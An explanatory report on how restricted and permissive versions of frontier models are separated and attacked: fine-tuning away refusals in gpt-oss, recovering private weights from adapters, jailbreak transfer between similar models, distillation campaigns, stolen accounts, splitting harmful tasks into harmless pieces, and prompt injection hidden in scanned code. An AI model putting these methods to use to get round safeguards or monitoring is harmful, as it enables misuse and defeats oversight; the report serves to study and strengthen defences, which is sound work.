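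The test made the attacker's job easy because each passage contained the answer. A real attacker has to find the right passage first, and someone who can do that could also read it without the model's help. It is less clear what happens when the model does the searching. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and models that know a field may also search it better, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

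A hosted model's ability to use supplied text could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user is asking.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Nobody can yet make restrictions last, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do with its restrictions removed. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it. They retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss versions, with OpenAI's own training methods.

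They made three kinds of altered model. One was trained to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. Another was also trained on biology tasks with a web browser. The last was trained on competition-style hacking challenges.

The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model beat the expert baseline. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk, scored higher than the altered model on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the altered model scored about the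 same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Hacking practice improved the model's performance little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up early. Every model scored zero without hints in simulated networks that required a sequence of steps. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

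According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used the study to assess whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's best training had not raised it that far. The company also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

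The comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because the researchers did not retrain the others in the same way. But they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, because their training sets were small and they did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had also roughly halved some biology data in pretraining, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. This was much milder than the filtering in Deep Ignorance.

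The models in the study are old, so its scores can't show whether a similar release would be safe today. The method will stay useful for longer, but few developers seem to use it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the main open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

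### The argument over open release

Critics of open release argue that publishing a restricted model amounts to publishing the permissive one. The evidence strongly supports this argument when the restriction is that the model refuses certain requests. Anyone who wants an altered model can usually download one that somebody else has made. Altered image models are already causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The critics' argument is weaker where the developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, because an altered copy lacks that knowledge until someone adds it.

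Defenders of open release mostly accept that people will remove the refusals, but argue that one more model gives attackers little extra help if other open models can already do the same things. This was a large part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. The argument's weakness is that each release becomes the baseline for the next. Ten models that each improve slightly on the last could together take open models to a dangerous level, even if no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the risk from what a model can do regardless of what other models exist.

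Open weights also have benefits that a hosted product cannot easily match. Outside researchers can examine and alter the model, and much of the evidence in this section and the two before it comes from such work on Llama and Qwen models. Users can keep private data on their own machines and do not need a company's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. Complaints about who gets into Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted access programs are a small example of that concern.

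The two sides disagree mainly about how capable a model must be before it matters whether its restrictions last, and less about whether they do. A developer can postpone deciding whether to release the weights by using a staged release, first offering the model through a hosted service and watching how people use it. This lets the developer find problems while it can still fix them, but the safeguards are no more durable once the weights are out.

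Open releases also affect restrictions on hosted models. The Singapore Consensus puts advanced open models only several months behind the leading closed ones. A classifier on a closed model may therefore lose much of its protective value within months, once an open model has the same abilities.

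## Does offering the permissive version make the restricted one easier to break?

Suppose two companies own identical models. One sells only a restricted version, and the other also sells a permissive version to verified users. People can attack the restricted version in the same ways at either company, and a thief who steals the weights gets the same network from either. Each company probably also keeps a helpful-only version for its own tests. Any extra risk at the second company must therefore come from what the permissive product lets outsiders do.

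Offering a permissive version could plausibly help people get around the restrictions in four ways. If the company publishes weights, outsiders can compare the versions and reconstruct what it kept private. An approved user can develop jailbreaks on the permissive version and try them on the restricted one, or train another model on the permissive version's answers. Somebody can also steal, buy or misuse access to the permissive version, which makes breaking the restricted one unnecessary. Of these, only misused access has led to a publicly reported incident involving Mythos.

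### Reconstructing a private backbone

When a company merges several adapters into a private backbone and publishes the resulting versions, outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the backbone by comparing only the published weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*.

Each published matrix of weights has the form

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

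where W is the private original and Mᵢ is the change that adapter i made. Outsiders know only W′ᵢ. With one version, they cannot tell which part is original. But every Mᵢ has low rank, so it can alter the matrix only in a limited way, and W must be a single matrix that differs from all the versions by changes of this limited kind. Each further version rules out more candidates.

Replacing one row of a matrix is a simple low-rank change. In this invented example, each version replaces a different row:

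| | Private original | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 5, 1 | 9, 4, 3 | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 5, 1 |
| Row 2 | 7, 3, 8 | 7, 3, 8 | 1, 6, 2 | 7, 3, 8 |
| Row 3 | 4, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 6 | 8, 0, 5 |

Someone who has only versions A and B can see that they differ in rows 1 and 2, but not which version has the original of each row. Adding version C reveals the originals, because for each row, at least two of the three versions now match. Real adapters spread their changes across the whole matrix, so recovering the original takes a numerical search instead of a majority vote.

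Horwitz and colleagues tested the idea on two image models and on the language model Mistral-7B. For each layer, they calculated the average squared difference between the recovered and true weights and took its base-10 logarithm. They then averaged these logarithms over the layers. A drop of 1 in this average means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Model | Versions compared | Error of a typical fine-tuned version | Error after recovery |
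|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, further trained on preferred responses | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

These errors are tiny, and the recovered Mistral model gave responses very similar to the original's. The calculation took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors and needed no training data. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website, so the method also worked on adapters that the researchers had not made.

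The method needs the weights of multiple versions, all made from the same backbone with low-rank adapters. It is less accurate with larger adapters. With the same number of versions, the squared error for the image classifier was more than a million times greater at rank 32 than at rank 8. Horwitz and colleagues did not test models whose makers had retrained all the weights, which they expected to be the hardest case. They knew of no defence against the method, but they also knew of no major model family whose developer had used low-rank adapters for safety training and published several versions.

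This route does not affect Fable and Mythos. Anthropic publishes neither model's weights, and the two sets are identical, so comparing them would reveal nothing. OpenAI also keeps the weights of its cyber models private. Even for an open-weight model, reconstructing the backbone adds little if the adapters only trained the model to refuse, because anyone can already cheaply train the refusals out of a single downloaded version. Reconstruction would add more if the developer had used adapters to erase knowledge, because the recovered backbone would contain that knowledge.

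Researchers have also used differences between paired models' outputs to shift the behaviour of a third model.

### Practising on a sibling

An approved user might find a jailbreak on the permissive version and then use it on the restricted one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak for one model works on another depends partly on how similar the two models are internally.

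They studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. A judge model scored each response from 0, for safe or irrelevant, to 1, for fully helpful with the harmful request. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average score, and counted it as successful on a second model if at least one response from that model scored 0.5 or higher.

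To compare the models' internals, the researchers used 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that produced the closest activations in a given model. They then measured how far two models agreed about which prompts were close:

Similarity = neighbouring pairs found in both models / neighbouring pairs found in either model

For example, if two models each have 100 neighbours for a prompt and share 60 of them, there are 140 different neighbours in total, so the similarity for that prompt is 60/140, or about 0.43.

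Among the 380 pairings, jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models. A jailbreak that was strong on one was likely to succeed on the other. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so low similarity did not guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether making two models more similar would increase transfer. They trained one model to imitate another using only the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and repeated this with three pairs of models from different families. The imitators' internal representations of prompts became more like those of the models they copied, and jailbreaks developed on the imitators became more effective against those models.

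Research on models with a common origin supports the same conclusion. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a published base model transferred better to its fine-tuned descendants than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. But a shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), a standard attack succeeded only about 11% to 24% of the time on merged models that shared a base model, although a specialised attack transferred better.

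Two versions fine-tuned from the same base model are probably very similar, so if both refuse a request, a jailbreak that works on the permissive version might well work on the restricted one. The permissive version is less useful for practising on requests that only the restricted version refuses, because it answers them without a jailbreak.

An attacker can also find a stand-in without the permissive version. The imitation experiments used only harmless answers, which a restricted version gives to any customer. A company that sells only a restricted version therefore faces much of the same risk, although it can try to detect people who collect its answers in bulk.

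Jailbreak transfer matters even less when classifiers outside the model separate the two versions, as they do with Fable and Mythos. Any jailbreak of the network should work on both, but an attacker who wants cyber help from Fable also has to get past its classifiers. The attacker could practise on Mythos to learn how to overcome the network's remaining refusals, but would have to experiment on Fable, as any customer can, to learn which requests its classifiers block.

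There appears to be no published test of whether access to a commercial permissive version helps people jailbreak its restricted sibling.

### Training a copy

Someone could train another model on the permissive version's answers instead of attacking the restricted version. Anthropic warns that a model distilled this way does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Whoever trains the copy could use it without classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and could publish its weights.

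The generally available Claude models have been distilled on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs (*Countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The largest was Alibaba's, which involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

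All of these campaigns targeted generally available models. Anthropic has not observed any attempt to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the PDF edition of the September report, covers seven kinds of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of its cases, also a distillation case, involved Fable or any other Mythos-class model. But Anthropic selected the cases and can report only what it detected.

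The report describes one attempt to copy Fable's cyber abilities. Anthropic says that researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, gave up after Fable's safeguards interfered with their work. They switched to two public models, Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of copies trained on data from the permissive and restricted versions, so it is unclear how much more dangerous the permissive version's data would make a copy. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distilling a leading model can improve a copy's biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. Someone can therefore gain a good deal from the restricted version alone. Mythos would add worked examples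 of tasks that Fable blocks, such as writing exploits, and those should teach the missing skills more directly.

Verification makes large-scale copying harder to hide. Anthropic's tier for authorised penetration testing allows an organisation 75 users by default. To match Alibaba's peak, each user would have to generate about 40,000 exchanges a day. That volume would stand out even if the users ran automated agents. A smaller collection of carefully chosen exploits would be harder to notice and might still be useful.

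Anthropic also tries to detect and frustrate distillation in several ways:

- It examines account metadata for signs of resellers, and tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together.
- It trains classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the model's abilities. When it is confident that requests belong to such a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.
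- Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.
- Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot change the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, because attackers often did this to make Claude reveal it.
- Accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country may have to verify their owner's identity.

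None of these measures can stop an approved customer from saving answers and passing them to someone else. The company can look for unusual use and end the customer's access, but it cannot retrieve the answers.

### Stolen accounts, resellers and insiders

In the clearest incident so far, a handful of people in a private Discord group reached Claude Mythos Preview without a jailbreak in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account. The group guessed where the model was by using one member's access as an Anthropic contractor and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. They had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

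Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The incident shows that a small group can bypass an access program quickly. It is weaker evidence that selling the permissive version creates the risk, because the group reportedly got in through a contractor rather than a customer. A company that sold only a restricted version might also let contractors use the unrestricted model for testing. The group also had no restricted version of the same model to attack, because Fable did not exist yet.

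Still, every new customer adds people who could leak access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that Anthropic had admitted only about 40 companies, but that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He considered a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a Discord group's success does not show that.

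A simple calculation supports his point about numbers. If each of n people has an independent chance q of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, an invented figure. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 100 people, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. An organisation that enrols its whole security department when only five people need the permissive version therefore adds risk for little benefit. Anthropic's limits on the number of users in its higher cyber tiers help reduce this risk.

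Thieves can also take over the accounts of approved users who have done nothing dishonest. In August 2026, Anthropic began locking people out of Claude accounts after malware had stolen their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). This kind of malware, called an infostealer, copies passwords and other data from a browser. The most useful item for the thieves was the cookie that shows a user has already logged in, because it let them use the account without a password or a two-factor code.

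Anthropic found no sign of a breach in its systems and did not say how many users had lost sessions, according to InternetUA's *Через крадіжку сесій. Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026). The company ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded charges it traced to the thieves. But logging a user out does not remove the malware, which can steal the next session.

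These were ordinary Claude accounts, and there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a Mythos session. But the same technique could let a thief into a Mythos customer's account if the session alone were enough to use it. OpenAI's requirement for phishing-resistant logins protects the login itself, but malware on the user's computer can copy the session afterwards.

Thieves could sell such an account. InternetUA cites researchers at the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, who found criminals trading access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. Some buyers reach the models through proxy services that charge less than an official subscription. Resellers also operate openly in parts of Beijing. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell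 Chinese customers access to Claude.

According to Anthropic, proxy services create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The identity checks for Mythos should make false identities less effective, but stolen keys avoid those checks because the real customer has already passed them. So far, there is no public evidence that resellers offer Mythos or OpenAI's cyber models, and no incident like the one in April appears to have become public involving the OpenAI models.

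A stolen account would change the economics of getting permissive behaviour. Suppose someone buys one for $5,000, each request costs $1 and 90% of requests succeed. These figures are also invented. In the cost formula from the first section, the purchase price takes the place of F, the cost of developing a jailbreak:

| Successful uses before the company closes the account | Expected cost per successful use |
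|---|---|
| 10 | About $501 |
| 100 | About $51 |
| 1,000 | About $6 |

Someone who buys access to an account with the permissive version doesn't need to know how to jailbreak a model, and the answers don't get worse, as they can with a jailbreak. The price per use depends mostly on how long the account lasts, so rapid detection is particularly important for the permissive version.

### Use that the company cannot see

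An AI company is unlikely to notice a stolen account if it has no record of how people use the account. Detecting theft therefore conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not store a business customer's prompts or the model's responses.

Anthropic suspended that arrangement for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Since 9 June 2026, its policy has been to keep prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The rule changed little for individual subscribers, because the company already kept their conversations for safety.

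Anthropic said at the launch that the records would help it correct mistaken blocks, find new jailbreaks, and detect attacks spread across many requests. For example, a request to scan a network may look harmless on its own but prove to be part of an intrusion when read alongside a week of requests from the same account. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it.

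The policy was a problem for organisations with confidential data, so in September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's safeguards still check for misuse. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had seen criminals steal business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking and health care.

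Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The announcement mentioned no such exception for Mythos. Some customers could therefore use the restricted version for a time without leaving a stored record, while the permissive version apparently stayed under the stricter rule. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that enterprise customers gained the option in November to keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system was in public beta by then.

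OpenAI has also restricted uses it cannot observe. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI warned when it introduced the model that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. The concern is greatest when customers reach the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is using it and why.

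Monitoring cannot catch all misuse. A dishonest penetration tester may send the same requests as an honest one, and the company may be unable to check whether the owner of the target system gave permission. Unusual volume, a new location or a sudden change of subject can reveal a stolen account, but an insider who misuses access slowly may show none of these signs.

### Could an approved route reduce jailbreaking?

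Offering a permissive version could also make the restricted one safer. Some people who try to get around a classifier are professionals with work to finish. If they can get approval within a few days, they have less reason to look for a jailbreak and are less likely to publish one that criminals can copy.

Offering a permissive version to approved users may also let a company block more in the public version. If Anthropic offered only Fable, blocking all exploit development would leave penetration testers without its best model for much of their work. Because testers can apply for Mythos, Anthropic can more easily block that work for the general public. OpenAI similarly argues that safeguards on general models can coexist with finer controls for higher-risk abilities, supported by stronger verification and a better view of how people use them.

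Even if only honest users switched to the approved route, attackers could become easier to find. Suppose 1,000 people try to bypass a classifier in a month, 900 for legitimate purposes and 100 for malicious ones. If 600 of the legitimate users get approval and stop trying, investigators have only 400 people to review, and the malicious share rises from 10% to 25%. But the 100 malicious users remain, and the company now has 600 more approved accounts that someone could steal.

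Nobody appears to have measured whether approved access reduces jailbreak attempts, and the changes to Fable since its launch don't settle the matter. Anthropic expanded its access programs in the same months that it narrowed the public version's cyber and biology blocks, so more approved access has not come with more public blocking. That doesn't disprove the argument, because the company might have blocked less from the beginning without those programs.

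The companies have the data to compare jailbreak attempts by the same customers before and after approval, using applicants still waiting for a decision as a comparison group. Anthropic could also compare attempts by American security firms with those by similar firms abroad during the period when only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Without a comparison group, a fall in attempts could just as easily be due to better classifiers or to attackers moving to another model, as Zhipu's researchers did.

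## Which designs make the gap harder to cross, and what do they cost?

A user who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the same network Mythos customers use. The user would gain less if the public version ran on a network that lacked the dangerous ability, but training a second network is expensive and can leave the public version worse at related work. Researchers are developing a cheaper alternative, in which one network stores chosen knowledge in parts the company can remove, but so far they have tested it only on fairly small models. For now, companies rely on several safeguards around one complete network. A few products also give customers the permissive model's results without letting them prompt it.

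### Separate models

Suppose a company trains a public model without dangerous biology and a second model with it for approved scientists. Jailbreaking the public model yields little on that subject because the model never learned it. The user would have to retrain the model, which a chat user cannot do, or find the missing information and paste it into the prompt.

Training every version separately is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a developer that wants to control access to four subjects. The developer needs one model that knows none of the four and one more for each subject. All five learn from nearly the same general text, so training them costs about five times as much as training one model, or $1 billion if one run costs $200 million. A customer approved for two subjects needs another model, and covering every combination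 of the four takes 16.

The company also has to keep each model running. If only a few hundred virologists use one of them, its processors will often sit idle, whereas a shared model can process requests from virologists and everyone else in the same batch.

A developer can save on training by building one model without any of the four subjects and then fine-tuning a copy for each. Training adapters instead of full copies saves on serving too. In the tests by Roland and colleagues, adapters did about as well as separately trained models. However, each adapter had only a small amount of specialist text to learn from, which suits adapters. With more text, they might do worse than separately trained models.

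Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* notes that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Discarding everything flagged would therefore remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones, and much of the harmless text probably covers neighbouring subjects such as medicine. A developer could discard less, but some of the hazardous documents would then stay in the training data.

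A company can avoid the filtering problem by selling the public an older or weaker model. Anthropic in effect did this from April to June 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations while everyone else used its earlier models. A jailbreak of an earlier model could not produce Mythos-level exploits. But programmers and office workers also went without the new model's improvements for work unrelated to hacking.

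### Knowledge in removable parts

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues described a way to get several versions from one training run in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, the software measures the model's error on a piece of text and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce that error. Any weight can change in response to any text, so knowledge of a subject ends up spread through the network. Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which text:

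1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for a subject, such as virology, and labels the training text on that subject.
2. The model processes a piece of text, and the software calculates the gradient as usual.
3. If the text has the virology label, the software multiplies the gradient by a mask. The mask is usually 1 for the reserved part, which lets it learn, and 0 elsewhere, which stops the rest of the network from learning.
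4. Ordinary text trains the rest of the network.
5. After training, the company sets the reserved part to zero in the restricted version and keeps it in the permissive one.

This invented example shows one training step on a virology paper:

| | Shared weight | Reserved weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Change that would reduce the error | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Mask for virology text | 0 | 1 |
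| After the step | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Training on the paper didn't change the shared weight, so deleting the reserved weight removes everything the model learned from the paper. Cloud and colleagues tried this with virology in a model of about 0.7 billion weights. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model stayed worse at virology even with some retraining.

Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when the labels are incomplete. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole network learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved part has already specialised in virology, so it responds most strongly to the unlabelled paper and absorbs much of its content. Deleting the reserved part then removes much of that knowledge too.

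In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It switches off the reserved part whenever the model trains on text known to be ordinary, so that the rest of the network learns to work alone. They first trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. They reserved only one of 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to each other) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. This worked better than filtering whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, although the model's English was slightly worse than a filtered model's. Across models from 8 million to 64 million weights, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the shared part of the larger models.

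They then trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took about 6% more computation than ordinary training. To test how well the removal lasted, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it matched a model that had learned the subject normally.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
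|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking therefore withstood retraining as long as the strictest filter did, and it gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping everything else. But 92 million tokens is a modest amount of text, and someone with the weights could cheaply retrain a model this small.

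### One network with several switches

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. They add a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and in their main experiment it also trained the shared network half the time. Training the shared network on this text more often makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of the knowledge behind when the company removes the module. During training on ordinary text, the software sometimes switches on a random module so the shared network learns to work with or without it.

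They measured the results with a compute ratio:

Compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same error / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as a model trained normally on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts as well as that model did 60% of the way through training. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for removed ones.

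In a small test using a model with 26 million weights and 48 kinds of children's story, GRAM scored 0.95 on the kinds it was meant to keep in its modules, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed kind, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Small models still score fairly high on removed subjects because general knowledge of language helps with any text.

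The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's performance was close to that of five filtered models on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects, but it took only as much training as one model. An unlearning method initially made the model forget, but a little fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

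GRAM did better than adapters in two ways that matter to a company with many customers. First, its four modules can be switched on in 16 combinations, and performance on virology stayed the same with all four on, while adapters interfered with each other when used together. Second, GRAM removed much more when the researchers labelled only half the training text. Its compute ratio on removed subjects, which is lower when more has been removed, was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

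The researchers have not shown that the method works at the scale of a leading model. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. Larger models did relatively worse on removed subjects, which suggests that the method could improve with size. However, the researchers trained the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, and the largest scored unexpectedly high on virology when it was meant to keep that subject, which they attribute to their settings.

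Several other questions remain open:

- The retraining attack used only about 500,000 tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text to recover some of the ability, as happens with filtering.
- They tested the models before post-training. Teaching a model to follow instructions might strengthen the separation or wear it away.
- They measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show exactly what a model could help someone do.
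- Some abilities may be too closely connected to separate. A module for hacking is useful only if the shared network can program, and a good programmer can work out some hacking without it.

Anthropic provided computing power for the larger experiments, and two of its researchers worked on them. Anthropic does not use the method to separate Fable from Mythos, since the two have identical weights.

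A company that used it would need the same server checks as for permission adapters, and a thief who copied the complete network would get every module. A developer that releases open weights could delete the dangerous modules before release.

### Several layers around one network

Fable combines several imperfect safeguards to make misuse difficult, an approach Anthropic calls defence in depth. Each safeguard changes a different part of the cost formula from the first section, F/N + (c + d·a)/p, and has its own weakness.

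| Layer | Effect on the formula | Cost to honest users | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server chooses the version from the login | Lowers p for anyone who can only change the prompt | Applications and identity checks | A stolen or misused approved account |
| Refusal training | Lowers p and raises F | Some refusals of harmless requests | A jailbreak of the main model |
| Classifiers | Lower p and raise F | Mistaken blocks and weaker fallback answers | Requests that look permitted |
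| Stored conversations and review | Raise d and lower N | Less privacy | Slow misuse, or work spread over many accounts |
| Account bans backed by identity checks | Raise d and a | Delays, and occasional mistaken bans | Stolen credentials |
| Rapid patching | Lowers N | More mistaken blocks after a hurried fix | Methods that nobody has detected |

Layers can do more together than separately. Each successful use of the hypothetical hosted model in the first section cost an attacker $1,600. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time, then of combining the changes.

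| Situation | Expected cost per successful use |
|---|---|
| Original example | $1,600 |
| A better classifier halves p, from 0.01 to 0.005 | $2,200 |
| Monitoring raises d, from 0.05 to 0.2 | $3,100 |
| Patching cuts N, from 10 to 2 | $5,600 |
| All three changes | $9,200 |
| All three layers fail (p is 0.5, d is 0 and N is 100) | $102 |

Together, the three changes raise the attacker's cost to more than the $7,700 expected from adding up their separate benefits. This is because the attacker needs more attempts when p is lower, and each attempt now carries a greater risk of losing an account. But the cost falls sharply if one trick defeats all the layers.

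One trick of this kind is to split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Refusal training, classifiers and human reviewers all depend on signs of harm, and each piece may contain none. In 10 sessions described in Anthropic's system card, testers from Trajectory Labs, without revealing their goal, asked Fable 5.1 for fixes, explanations and small tools that its rules allow. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers needed a weaker model to turn the pieces into an attack. Stored conversations could help a company notice such a pattern, unless the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts or companies.

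A thief who steals a Mythos account also gets past the login, the identity check and the relaxed classifiers at once. Stealing the model's weights bypasses nearly all the layers of protection. Separate models and removable parts protect better against a jailbreak, because an attacker who gets past every other safeguard still has to supply the missing ability.

Layers also take a lot of work to maintain. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It later began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks. A company that trains a model with removable parts does most of the work once, though it would still need people to run its access program.

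### Products that return only results

Claude Security limits what a breach could yield in another way. Its customers receive findings from Mythos but cannot prompt it. Even if Mythos could exploit a flaw it found, the product would normally return only a description of the flaw and a suggested fix.

However, the customer still chooses the code and could hide instructions to Mythos in it. The product would then have to ignore those instructions or block any improper output before the customer saw it. Requiring a person to approve each patch does not help, because that person works for the customer. There appears to be no published test of how well Claude Security resists such an attack.

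Accurate results can also help an attacker, who could scan open-source software or stolen code, learn where the flaws are and use another model to exploit them. The suggested fix would often make the flaw easier to understand. This risk is limited because, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was about as good as the publicly available Opus 5 at finding flaws and much better only at exploiting them. A results-only product therefore helps attackers find flaws, which Opus 5 can already do about as well, but doesn't give them Mythos's greater ability to exploit them.

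The design works only for tasks that the company can define in advance, such as scanning code or perhaps checking whether a planned laboratory order is dangerous. A penetration tester needs to work with the model directly to respond to whatever they find in a network, and so does a biologist developing an idea over several weeks.

### What users of the restricted version lose

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate differs widely between users. The security firm CovertSwarm writes in *Claude Fable 5* that for people in its field, "that 5% is the job". Suppose 1,000 people each have one session, and 50 of them get a fallback. If those 50 include all 40 security workers in the group, the fallback rate is 100% for security workers and about 1% for everyone else.

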